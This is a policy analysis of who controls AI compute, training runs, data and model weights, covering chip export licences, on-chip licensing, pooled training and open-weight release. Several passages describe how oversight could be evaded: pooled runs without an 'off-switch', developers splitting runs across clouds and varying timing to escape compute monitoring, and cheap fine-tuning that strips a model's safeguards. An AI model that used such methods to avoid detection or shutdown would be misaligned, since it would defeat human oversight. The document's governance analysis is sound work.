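Governments ration chips through export licences, and the American government has the most to ration because American companies design most of the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the American licences. In late 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a processor now two generations old, to approved buyers in China. BIS then said it would judge applications case by case, with the United States taking a quarter of the revenue. Using data released by a congressional committee, Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia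 and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 by May 2026. Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 out of about 950,000.

Even with a US licence, a sale needed permission from China's government, which came only around the middle of the year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in the following quarter and then stopped shipping, even where it held a licence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason. Alibaba therefore needed the agreement of BIS, China's government and Nvidia, any of which could block the sale. Critics in Congress objected that BIS had approved too much, since the Pentagon has linked several of the buyers to China's military. BIS told the Associated Press that its rule imposes strict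 security conditions on applicants (*Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). Nvidia said its shipments were limited and legal, and AMD said it complies with export law.

Until 19 November 2026, when BIS closed much of the route, a Chinese company could also avoid the licence by renting the chips in another country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips sent anywhere in the world now need a licence if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That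 is about 750 H100s, or less than a two-thousandth of what OpenAI uses. Linked data centres count as one. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres who their customers are, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that BIS treats a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use.

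A data centre in Malaysia with a large Chinese tenant may therefore need US permission to serve that tenant, although neither the operator nor the tenant is American. BIS's legal power to require this is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, and had asked Congress for a new law on remote access. BIS (2026) presents the change as a way to stop companies getting round existing limits on shipments.

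Nvidia had begun its own rationing shortly before. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia can enforce this without a statute, because an operator that ignores it may not get the next generation of chips.

None of these vetoes is complete. Researchers cited by Epoch AI estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024. That is about a tenth of what Chinese companies own, and far too little to close the gap with any large American cloud company. Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips may matter more in the long run. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed.

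### Why compute looks governable

Chips attract regulators because they are physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the usual argument in three properties. Compute is *detectable*, since a large training run needs buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is *excludable*, since a seller can refuse a buyer. It is *quantifiable*, since one can count the floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs, and use the total as a rough guide to a model's capability. Data and algorithms have these properties to a lesser degree because anyone can copy them. Regulating AI through compute also depends on supply staying concentrated, so that a regulator has only a few companies to deal with.

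The European Union's AI Act relies on the third property. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. But regulators depend on developers to report their own totals, and Ansari finds no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies could help, because they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Researchers have trained classifiers that distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. They tested these on customers who were not trying to hide, and a customer who was could divide a run among several providers.

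Another weakness of measuring training compute is that a developer can get more capability out of a model after training, by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would take $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps $10^{24}$ in one that uses much more compute per question. The second model would fall well below the European threshold.

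Some engineers would therefore meter use on the chip itself. In one design, by Petrie, small security blocks spread across the chip each hold a usage allowance, which falls with every authorised computation. When it reaches zero, the block shuts off the logic it guards until it receives a new licence with a valid cryptographic signature. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Having so many blocks makes the design hard to defeat all at once, but they are exposed across the whole chip.

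Petrie and colleagues' other design puts a single "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof case and routes everything entering or leaving the AI chip through that processor. This design is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure and may slow the chip down, though nobody has measured by how much. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters already in Nvidia's chips. Engineers built these to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner.

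None of the purpose-built designs has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough new chips are in use, or five and a half to eight years in all. Chips already in data centres would have no meter. Chip manufacturing may become less concentrated over about the same period, which would weaken the reason for starting with the hardware.

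### One switch for everyone

Once a chip has been exported under licence, its owner can run it for years, whatever Washington decides later. With an on-chip licence, the chip would need fresh authorisation to keep running, so whoever signs the licences could stop any owner's machines, even though the ownership figures would look the same. This would concentrate control more than any other change to the compute layer, and a government that feared American pressure would have good reason to refuse such chips.

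Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if countries without their own hardware lose access to open weights, they must either rely more on a few foreign clouds or turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised services, where nobody can check what they do. Gomes still favours hardware controls, run by a multilateral body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

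Control over licences depends on who holds the signing keys and how many of them must sign. If $n$ bodies hold keys and a licence needs $k$ signatures, any $n-k+1$ of them can block it by refusing to sign. If one vendor holds the only key, it decides alone. If five governments hold keys and three must sign, it takes three refusals to block a licence. If all five must sign, each can veto any licence, which may be worse than the single vendor. Petrie's design stores the public keys in memory that the factory fixes permanently, so governments would have to agree on the key-holders before TSMC made the chips. A country might worry that the designer had added a key of its own, and would need to inspect the design and the factory to check.

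### Public machines

A government can also buy chips and lend them out, but few have much to lend. Gomes cites a survey that found that only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries offered the processors that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 of those regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

The United Kingdom's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. At the end of that year, OpenAI was using about 320 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI, and more than 70 times as much as JUPITER, a European machine in Germany with about 24,000 chips. Researchers apply to public bodies for time on such machines, so a university can get capacity without a cloud company's approval. This disperses control over compute, but only at a scale that suits academic experiments and the testing of open-weight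 models, not frontier training.

The American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, began in 2024 as a pilot that relied heavily on donations, including $20 million in cloud credits pledged by Microsoft. The National Science Foundation leads the selection of projects, but each donor decides how much to give and whether to give again. The British and German machines depend instead on Nvidia for their chips, and any replacement will have to join the same queue. Researchers who need more than these programmes offer have to rent from the large clouds, unless they can combine smaller machines that belong to many owners.

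## Training runs spread over many owners' computers

*Pooled training* means training one model on computers that belong to many owners. Its supporters hope that people who each control one machine can together do the work of a data centre. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish it from one company spreading a run over several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, although both rely on the same engineering. They reserve the word "decentralised" for community runs with no central coordinator, and in 2025 they found no protocol that had fully eliminated the coordinator. The largest pooled runs have all had some kind of coordinator, so control over a run depends largely on what its coordinator can decide.

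### One round of training

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted the text, and calculate a *gradient*, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. Inside a data centre the machines average their gradients after every step, over links that carry up to 3.2 terabits a second. The machines in a pooled run, called nodes, may have only 500 megabits a second, so they have to exchange data less often and send less each time.

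The usual method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. At the start of round $t$, each of $R$ nodes holds the same weights $\theta^{(t)}$. Node $r$ takes $H$ ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, ends up with weights $\theta_r^{(t,H)}$, and works out how far it has moved:

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}$$

The nodes then exchange these differences, average them and update the shared model:

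$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_r^{(t)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. When it equals 1, the new model is the average of the nodes' models. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of each round's update into the next.

Nodes usually compress the differences before sending them. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that cuts the differences into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a chunk needs $64 \times 14 = 896$ bits instead of $4{,}096 \times 32 = 131{,}072$, about 146 times fewer. Each node keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's differences, so small changes that continue in the same direction are eventually sent.

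If strangers can join, somebody has to check their work, because a node might send useless work or copy its neighbour to collect a reward. Covenant-72B relied on a *validator*, a program that applies a node's changes to the model and measures whether the model's predictions improve on a small sample of text. The validator runs this test on text it had assigned to the node and on other text. If predictions improve more on the other text, the node gets a negative score, since it probably did not train on what it was given. The validator then chooses whose work counts in that round. The protocol also scales each submission to the median size, so that nobody can take over the model by sending an enormous change.

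After the last round, the developers save the weights as a *checkpoint* and publish it, often with a second version that they have trained further on example conversations. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, did this further training without the pool.

### What infrequent exchange saves

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained the 10-billion-weight model INTELLECT-1 with outside contributors in 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) puts 100 training steps at about 38 minutes on a node of eight H100s, or 23 seconds a step. At 32 bits per weight, one gradient is $10^{10} \times 32 = 3.2 \times 10^{11}$ bits, or 40 gigabytes. At 500 megabits a second, a node that uploaded its gradient after every step would spend 640 seconds uploading for every 23 seconds of training.

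The table extends the estimate to 500 steps, which take 190 minutes to compute.

| Exchange | Sent by each node | Time spent sending | Share of time left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 32 bits per weight | 20 terabytes | 3.7 days | 3% |
| Every 100 steps, 8 bits per weight | 50 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 93% |
| Every 500 steps, 8 bits per weight | 10 gigabytes | under 3 minutes | 99% |

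INTELLECT-1 used the schedule in the middle row, which cuts traffic 400-fold. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes a steady connection and one upload per exchange. INTELLECT-1's nodes instead passed data around a ring, which nearly doubles the traffic. In the actual run, the median exchange took 103 seconds between American nodes and 469 seconds when the ring spanned the world. The worldwide setup still spent 83% of its time training.

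Pooled training loses some quality because nodes drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which 500 steps between exchanges did little harm, but the harm grew with the number of nodes. Going from one node to eight reduced quality as much as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 nodes, a pooled run would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one to reach the same quality. Pooled training therefore saves bandwidth partly by using more chips, which its contributors are short of.

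### The runs so far

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of one. The table uses this rule to estimate the compute for three pooled runs and for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023. Lidin and colleagues used the same software to test all four models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

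| Model | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could join | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | Approved contributors | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | Approved contributors | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1% |
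| LLaMA-2-70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | Meta only | 65.6% |

Thirty companies and individuals lent machines to train INTELLECT-1 over 42 days, with at most 14 nodes (112 H100s) running at once on three continents. In Prime Intellect's own tests, which gave each model a few worked examples first, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, between Meta's first LLaMA models with 7 billion weights (35.1%) and 13 billion (46.9%). A model of its size and training budget should score about that, so pooling machines seems to have done it little harm.

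For its next model, INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect pooled a different kind of work, using reinforcement learning to further train an existing model with 32 billion weights. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that score well. More than 800 nodes wrote the attempts, and separate training nodes used the scored attempts to change the weights. Writing the attempts took about four times as much compute as the training, and it is easy to share out because it needs little communication. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, though nobody knows whether pooling was the cause. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

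Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the first run of Consilience, a model from the start-up Nous Research, while the project was still going. The checkpoint scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a test with four answer choices per question.

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that pooled computers can train a fairly large model. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 16.9 per round, and communication took about 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of training. The model roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU after training on about half as many tokens, but trailed it on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a passage (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uncontrolled, since the models differ in training data and recipe. Web data sets have improved since 2023, which may account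 for part of the result. LLaMA-2-70B is also three years old, so a model that roughly matches it is still far behind the leading ones.

### The distance to the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that compute in pooled runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years. Epoch AI itself estimated five and a half years, which would mean pooled runs catch up in 2031.

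Covenant-72B appeared three months after that estimate and did not narrow the gap. Its $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP is within the range Epoch AI had given for earlier pooled runs, and less than twice Consilience's total. One run is weak evidence against a five-year trend, but the trend began with tiny projects, which can grow twentyfold far more cheaply than large ones.

Whether growth can continue depends on how many machines people will lend or rent out. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that rate would give about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and that sum would pay for a gigawatt AI data centre that could train a model with $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. From these cases Epoch AI concludes that pooled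 networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

The Bitcoin comparison assumes that contributors to AI training will be paid as reliably as Bitcoin's miners, who receive newly issued coins. A project that gives its model away has no obvious income to pay contributors with. Kryś and colleagues list as an open question how pooled training could make money. They estimated in 2025 that the main start-ups had raised about $145 million in total, a two-hundredth of the value of Bitcoin's mining equipment. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) complain that the industry has concentrated on showing that pooled training is feasible and has not yet rigorously compared its costs with those of centralised training.

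Large companies can also use the methods that pooled projects invent. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI, its publisher, expects developers to build multi-gigawatt single sites first. Better low-communication methods may therefore let more participants train models below the frontier while removing a limit on the largest companies.

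### Who decides inside a run

The table sets out who made the main decisions in the two pooled runs with the fullest accounts.

| Decision | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting nodes | Prime Intellect approved contributors and linked their machines through a private network | Anyone with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could submit work; the validator chose up to 20 nodes a round |
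| Choosing data | The developers | The developers; the validator marked down nodes that trained on something else |
| Changing the recipe | The developers | The developers |
| Rewards | None; contributors donated machine time | Set by the validator's scores |
| Final weights | Published for anyone to download | Published under the permissive Apache licence |

Covenant-72B let anyone with the necessary hardware join without approval, but its developers made the other decisions. Few individuals own that hardware, a data-centre server with eight B200s. When too few nodes took part, the developers held the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. When the error stopped falling near the end, they cut $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.65. Contributors could accept these changes or leave.

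Whoever runs the validator and writes its scoring rule can exclude any node, and the concentration indices would miss this power. If 17 nodes contribute updates of equal size, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the HHI is $1/17$, or about 0.06, which indicates almost ideal dispersal. But an average of 24.4 nodes submitted work in each round and the validator counted only 16.9, turning away about three in ten.

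No single node could do the same to the project. Covenant AI kept slightly more nodes active than it needed, so that another could replace any that dropped out. INTELLECT-1 had less spare capacity. When four of its twelve nodes dropped out at once, training became unstable and the developers went back to a saved checkpoint. A few contributors acting together could have delayed that run, at least until Prime Intellect found replacements.

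Even the number of contributors is uncertain. Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as a minimum because they counted network identities, which can pass from one owner to another. But one owner might also hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent owners.

### Coins and votes

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network on which participants do AI work for rewards in the network's own coin. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the general design of such networks. Miners contribute data or computing, and validators score what they contribute. Other coin holders, called delegators, lock up coins behind a miner or validator they trust and receive part of its rewards. The locked coins are its *stake*. Separate governance rules determine who can change the protocol, select validators and settle disputes.

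Lui and colleagues assess decentralisation by whether data stay with their owners, how the computers are connected, who owns the model, how rewards work, and who governs. They count a system as decentralised AI if it meets "some or all" of these conditions. This is lenient, because a network could qualify by paying contributors automatically even if one company made every decision about training. Allen and colleagues repeat the harsher judgement that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

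Finding out who controls such a network would require measuring stake after delegation. Suppose a thousand people each hold 0.1% of the coins, and all of them delegate to one of three equally popular validators. Delegation raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration from 0.001 to 0.33 and cuts the number needed for a majority from 501 holders to two validators. The holders keep some control if they can move their stake quickly, but many will not bother. Lidin and colleagues report how many nodes contributed to Covenant-72B but not the shares of stake, so their participation figures cannot show who could have changed the validator or its rules.

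### Taking the model and leaving

Every node in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B held a complete copy of the current model, because the DiLoCo training method requires one. A contributor who disliked the developers' decisions could have left with that copy before anyone published the weights. That is a stronger exit than any customer of a private model has. But a dissenter with a single server could use or adapt the unfinished model and could hardly finish training it.

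Other projects split the model itself among the nodes, so a machine too small to hold all of it can still take part. Pluralis Research, another start-up, has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way and one with 7.5 billion through a network of volunteers. Each of its nodes handles a few layers and sends its intermediate results, compressed up to 100-fold, to the next node.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, go further by letting each node train its part of the model without waiting for the others. Normally an early layer can learn only from an error signal that has passed back through every later layer. BlockTrain splits the model into a chain of blocks, and each block learns to recover the same correct text from a version hidden under a different amount of random noise. A coordinator averages the updates for each block and assembles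 the blocks into one model.

The results come from small experiments. On Wikipedia text, three blocks of four layers each reached a prediction error of 1.36, against about 1.32 for a conventional model. In a simulated slow network, the error was almost unchanged when 86% of updates arrived in time (1.913 against 1.910) and rose to 2.29 when only 22% did. A run on three computers connected over the public internet reduced the error from 5.58 to 1.81. Toth and Oprisa claim that a worker needs about 500 times less memory for training than the full model does. One would expect three blocks to reduce memory only about threefold, so they must be comparing against a much larger model than the one they trained.

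Dividing the model lets more people join, but they have less to take with them if they leave. Each contributor has only a fragment that is useless alone, and whoever assembles the parts has the only complete model. A project can make up for this by promising open release, but contributors then depend on that promise, whereas under DiLoCo they already have the model.

### Whether anyone can switch it off

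Today, a government can stop a dangerous model even if its weights are public, because running it at scale takes specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, and the government can go to their owners. Kryś and colleagues point out that pooled training on a true peer-to-peer network would remove this option. Nodes would average their work directly with one another and verify it with cryptographic proofs, and if one machine failed or the police seized it, the rest would reorganise and carry on. They call this the "no off-switch" problem, though in their presentation of the paper they mark AI that nobody can shut down as speculative.

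Existing runs could be stopped in several ways. INTELLECT-1 needed no central server to average its updates, but each node had to send a signal to a master record every two seconds, and the system dropped any node that sent none for six seconds. Whoever ran that record could have ended the run. Covenant-72B would have stopped if its validator had, because the nodes would have had no way to determine whose work to include. The people running the nodes could have started another validator, but only if most of them agreed on which one to follow.

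Hosting companies are another point of control. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and INTELLECT-1's private network ran on a service called Tailscale. Either company could have closed the accounts, much as Verio once cut off The Thing. That would have interrupted the run but not ended it, because other firms sell similar services. A court order against the developers would probably have done more damage, since they supplied the data and the mid-run corrections. Engineers could remove all of these dependencies, but nobody has yet done so at scale.

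Control over chips is harder to remove by design, but it only works for large runs. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even when it is spread over many sites, so a government can track them through their purchases. Their argument is convincing for frontier runs, which need an enormous number of chips even when divided. It has little bearing on a run like Covenant-72B, which could use about 160 chips at a time if each of its 20 places went to a minimum-size node.

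Thresholds based on training compute would also miss such a run. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a node that took part throughout did about 0.3% of the threshold. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, but no contributor to a run like this would trigger a warning. Even if a pooled run reached the threshold, each of 17 equal contributors would have done about 6% of the work, and the cloud companies would notice only if they shared their records.

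The same methods would help a single developer hide a large run by splitting it among several clouds. Kryś and colleagues suggest that investigators could look for groups of machines that exchange data at regular intervals. But INTELLECT-1's nodes communicated only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the timing to disguise the pattern. Reinforcement learning needs even less communication, and Transformer names it as the development most likely to make runs harder to track.

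Once contributors or the public have a checkpoint, a regulator has to target the machines that run it, and those may eventually be spread out too. Toth and Oprisa ran a model of up to 75.8 billion weights across computers in three regions, and got about 4.5 tokens a second at the largest size. The weights were random, which is enough to time the network but produces no meaningful text. The test also needed data-centre chips and a coordinator, so an owner could still have shut it down.

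## Data, model weights and the terms of access

Developers collect most of their training text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save them. A publisher can list the crawlers it refuses in robots.txt, a small file on its website, but a crawler can ignore the file. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited about 14,000 websites that supply three popular training sets, including C4, Google's cleaned copy of part of the web. Within a year, new restrictions had closed off about 5% of the text in C4 but more than 28% of its best-maintained sources.

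These refusals became somewhat more effective in July 2025, when Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. This gives more site owners control over access, but they depend on one company to enforce it. A block also stops only future visits, so copies of older pages remain in public archives such as Common Crawl and in the developers' own files.

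Some publishers sell their text instead. In May 2024 News Corp licensed its newspapers to OpenAI in a deal that *The Wall Street Journal*, which it owns, valued at more than $250 million over five years. A small website is unlikely to get such a contract, because a developer can do without its text. In the earlier bargaining model, a developer facing nine interchangeable websites keeps nine-tenths of the proceeds, but if the websites bargain as one, they get half.

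Garrido-Merchán describes two legal forms that would let small data holders act together. In a data trust, a trustee manages the pooled data and owes a legal duty to the people the data describe. A data cooperative works like a credit union, with members owning the body that looks after their data. Either could refuse a developer on behalf of thousands of people, though this would constrain the developer only if it had no equally good source elsewhere.

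Refusing access to data has little effect once a model has learned from it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but left its trained models in use.

Usage records are harder for outsiders to get than web pages. The operator of a hosted model can see what people ask, which answers they reject and where the model fails at long tasks, and can use this to improve the next version if its privacy terms allow. A developer that gives its weights away loses these records when others run the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat the loss mainly as a safety problem, since the developer can no longer detect abuse or trace it to anyone. It is also a commercial disadvantage, because whoever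 runs the downloaded model gets the records instead.

### Data that stay with their owners

The standard method of federated learning weights each participant's update by how much data it has. If participant $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ records and its training produces weights $\theta_k$, the new shared model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k.$$

Suppose three hospitals hold 80,000, 15,000 and 5,000 patient records, and their weights in the average are proportional to their records, at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If the aggregator, the party that combines the updates, counts hospitals equally instead, the largest hospital's weight falls from 0.80 to 0.33 and the smallest's rises from 0.05 to 0.33. Each hospital still holds the same records and has full control over them. The aggregator also chooses who takes part in each round, when training stops and who receives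 the finished model, unless a contract gives the hospitals a vote.

The aggregator may even learn what is in the records, because researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates that participants send. *Secure aggregation* reduces this risk. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number $r$, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If the first sends $u_1 + r$ and the second $u_2 - r$, the aggregator can compute $u_1 + u_2$ but neither update alone. But then nobody can check a single update for sabotage, as Covenant-72B's validator did, so the participants have to trust one another to send honest updates.

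A hospital can leave before any round, but what the model learned from its records in earlier rounds stays in the weights. Removing it reliably means retraining without that hospital's records, which only the aggregator can organise.

### Modules that an owner can take back

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, tried to make that removal cheap. They worked mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and used a *mixture of experts*, a model in which some of the weights sit in separate modules and a router picks a few modules for each token. If $x$ is the model's internal representation of a token, $M_i$ is module $i$ and $S$ is the set of modules the router picks, the output is

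$$y = \sum_{i \in S} p_i(x)\,M_i(x), \qquad p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per module, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The developers first train an ordinary model, called the anchor, on public data. Each data owner downloads the anchor, adds a module, and trains it on private data while the anchor's weights stay fixed. The owner then sends back the module and its row of $W$, whose starting values come from a numerical summary of the owner's text. The modules fit together without joint training because every owner trained against the same anchor. To remove an owner's data, the host deletes the owner's module and its row.

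The largest version had 37 billion weights, with 20 billion active for any one token. These figures fit eight modules of roughly 4.25 billion weights each, four of them active at a time, plus about 3 billion shared weights. One module held public data and the other seven covered fields such as news, code and law. On 31 tasks, the combined model did better than the separately trained models and scored about 10% higher than models made by merging them in other ways. Leaving out the news module lowered performance on news tasks but barely changed it on others.

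These results show that a data source can be removed from a working model with almost no loss. But the researchers assembled the seven private collections themselves as stand-ins, so the experiment did not test whether real owners would take part or how they would settle disputes. Whoever hosts the assembled model also holds a copy of every module and could keep using one after its owner asked for it back. An owner has control only if it runs the module on its own machines or can enforce a contract against the host. If the developers publish the modules, nobody can recall them.

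Whoever trains the anchor has a smaller degree of control, because every owner depends on them and replacing the anchor with a better one would mean retraining all the modules.

### Three ways to give out a model

A developer can keep a model behind a hosted interface, publish its weights openly, or send the weights under a licence to applicants it approves, in which case they are called *gated*. The table gives the usual terms, though contracts vary.

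| | Hosted interface | Gated weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient can inspect | Answers | Weights, seldom the training data | Weights, seldom the training data |
| Recipient can change | Instructions, and the model's behaviour if the developer sells further training | The weights | The weights |
| Recipient can keep after a dispute | Saved answers, within the contract's limits | The files, but perhaps not the right to use them | The files, and usually the right to use them |
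| Recipient can redistribute | Answers, or a product built on the interface | Normally nothing without permission | The original and altered versions, within the licence |
| Developer can still withdraw | The current model and all later ones | The licence, later versions and approval of new applicants | Later versions and its own download page |

Gating is the least stable arrangement because it depends on the good conduct of every recipient. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted the files for anyone to download. A developer can also choose to open a model later, but nobody can reverse an open release, which is why Tse and colleagues call it one-directional.

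Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights itself. The framework lists what a developer gives up on releasing weights, including the power to choose who gets access, monitor use and roll back a faulty version. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds before release because the developer can do little afterwards.

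Users can weaken a model's safeguards even through a hosted interface. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for under 20 cents, through OpenAI's own service for adapting models. But a developer that sells further training can inspect the examples, refuse them or close the account, and it can do none of this once the weights are on somebody else's computer. Gomes therefore goes too far in concluding that restricting downloads misses the real weakness, which is further training.

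### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a tool for writing software with AI models from several developers. OpenAI had supplied it with models for almost four years when SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, bought it in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November, after 76 days, the longest notice the contract permitted, and to supply no new models in the meantime.

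OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated its terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. Musk was referring to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A tool like Cursor handles many answers from its suppliers' models, so a supplier has reason to care who owns it.

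OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access on 12 November without setting a new cutoff date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. The agreement also contains stronger protections over the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company has disclosed the financial terms.

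Why OpenAI changed its mind is unclear. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports guesses from the technology site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, and SpaceX, which had paid $60 billion for the tool, may have wanted to keep a popular supplier and perhaps rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. Clubic notes that none of this is confirmed.

The case does show how much a developer that hosts its own models can do. OpenAI had the right and the practical means to end supply, and it could hold back new models while the two sides talked. Its bargaining power was more limited, because Cursor also sells other developers' models and OpenAI would have lost customers. Programmers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor had no part in the decision, although they could have gone to OpenAI directly. If Cursor had been running an open-weight model on rented machines,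 the model's developer could have withheld only later versions, but the owner of the machines could still have refused to serve Cursor.

### What the developer keeps after an open release

After an open release, the developer keeps almost everything that went into making the model and still chooses what to train next. Tse and colleagues note that most models people call open source come without the training data or the full training process. Outsiders can alter such a model, but they can't rebuild it or check what data it was trained on.

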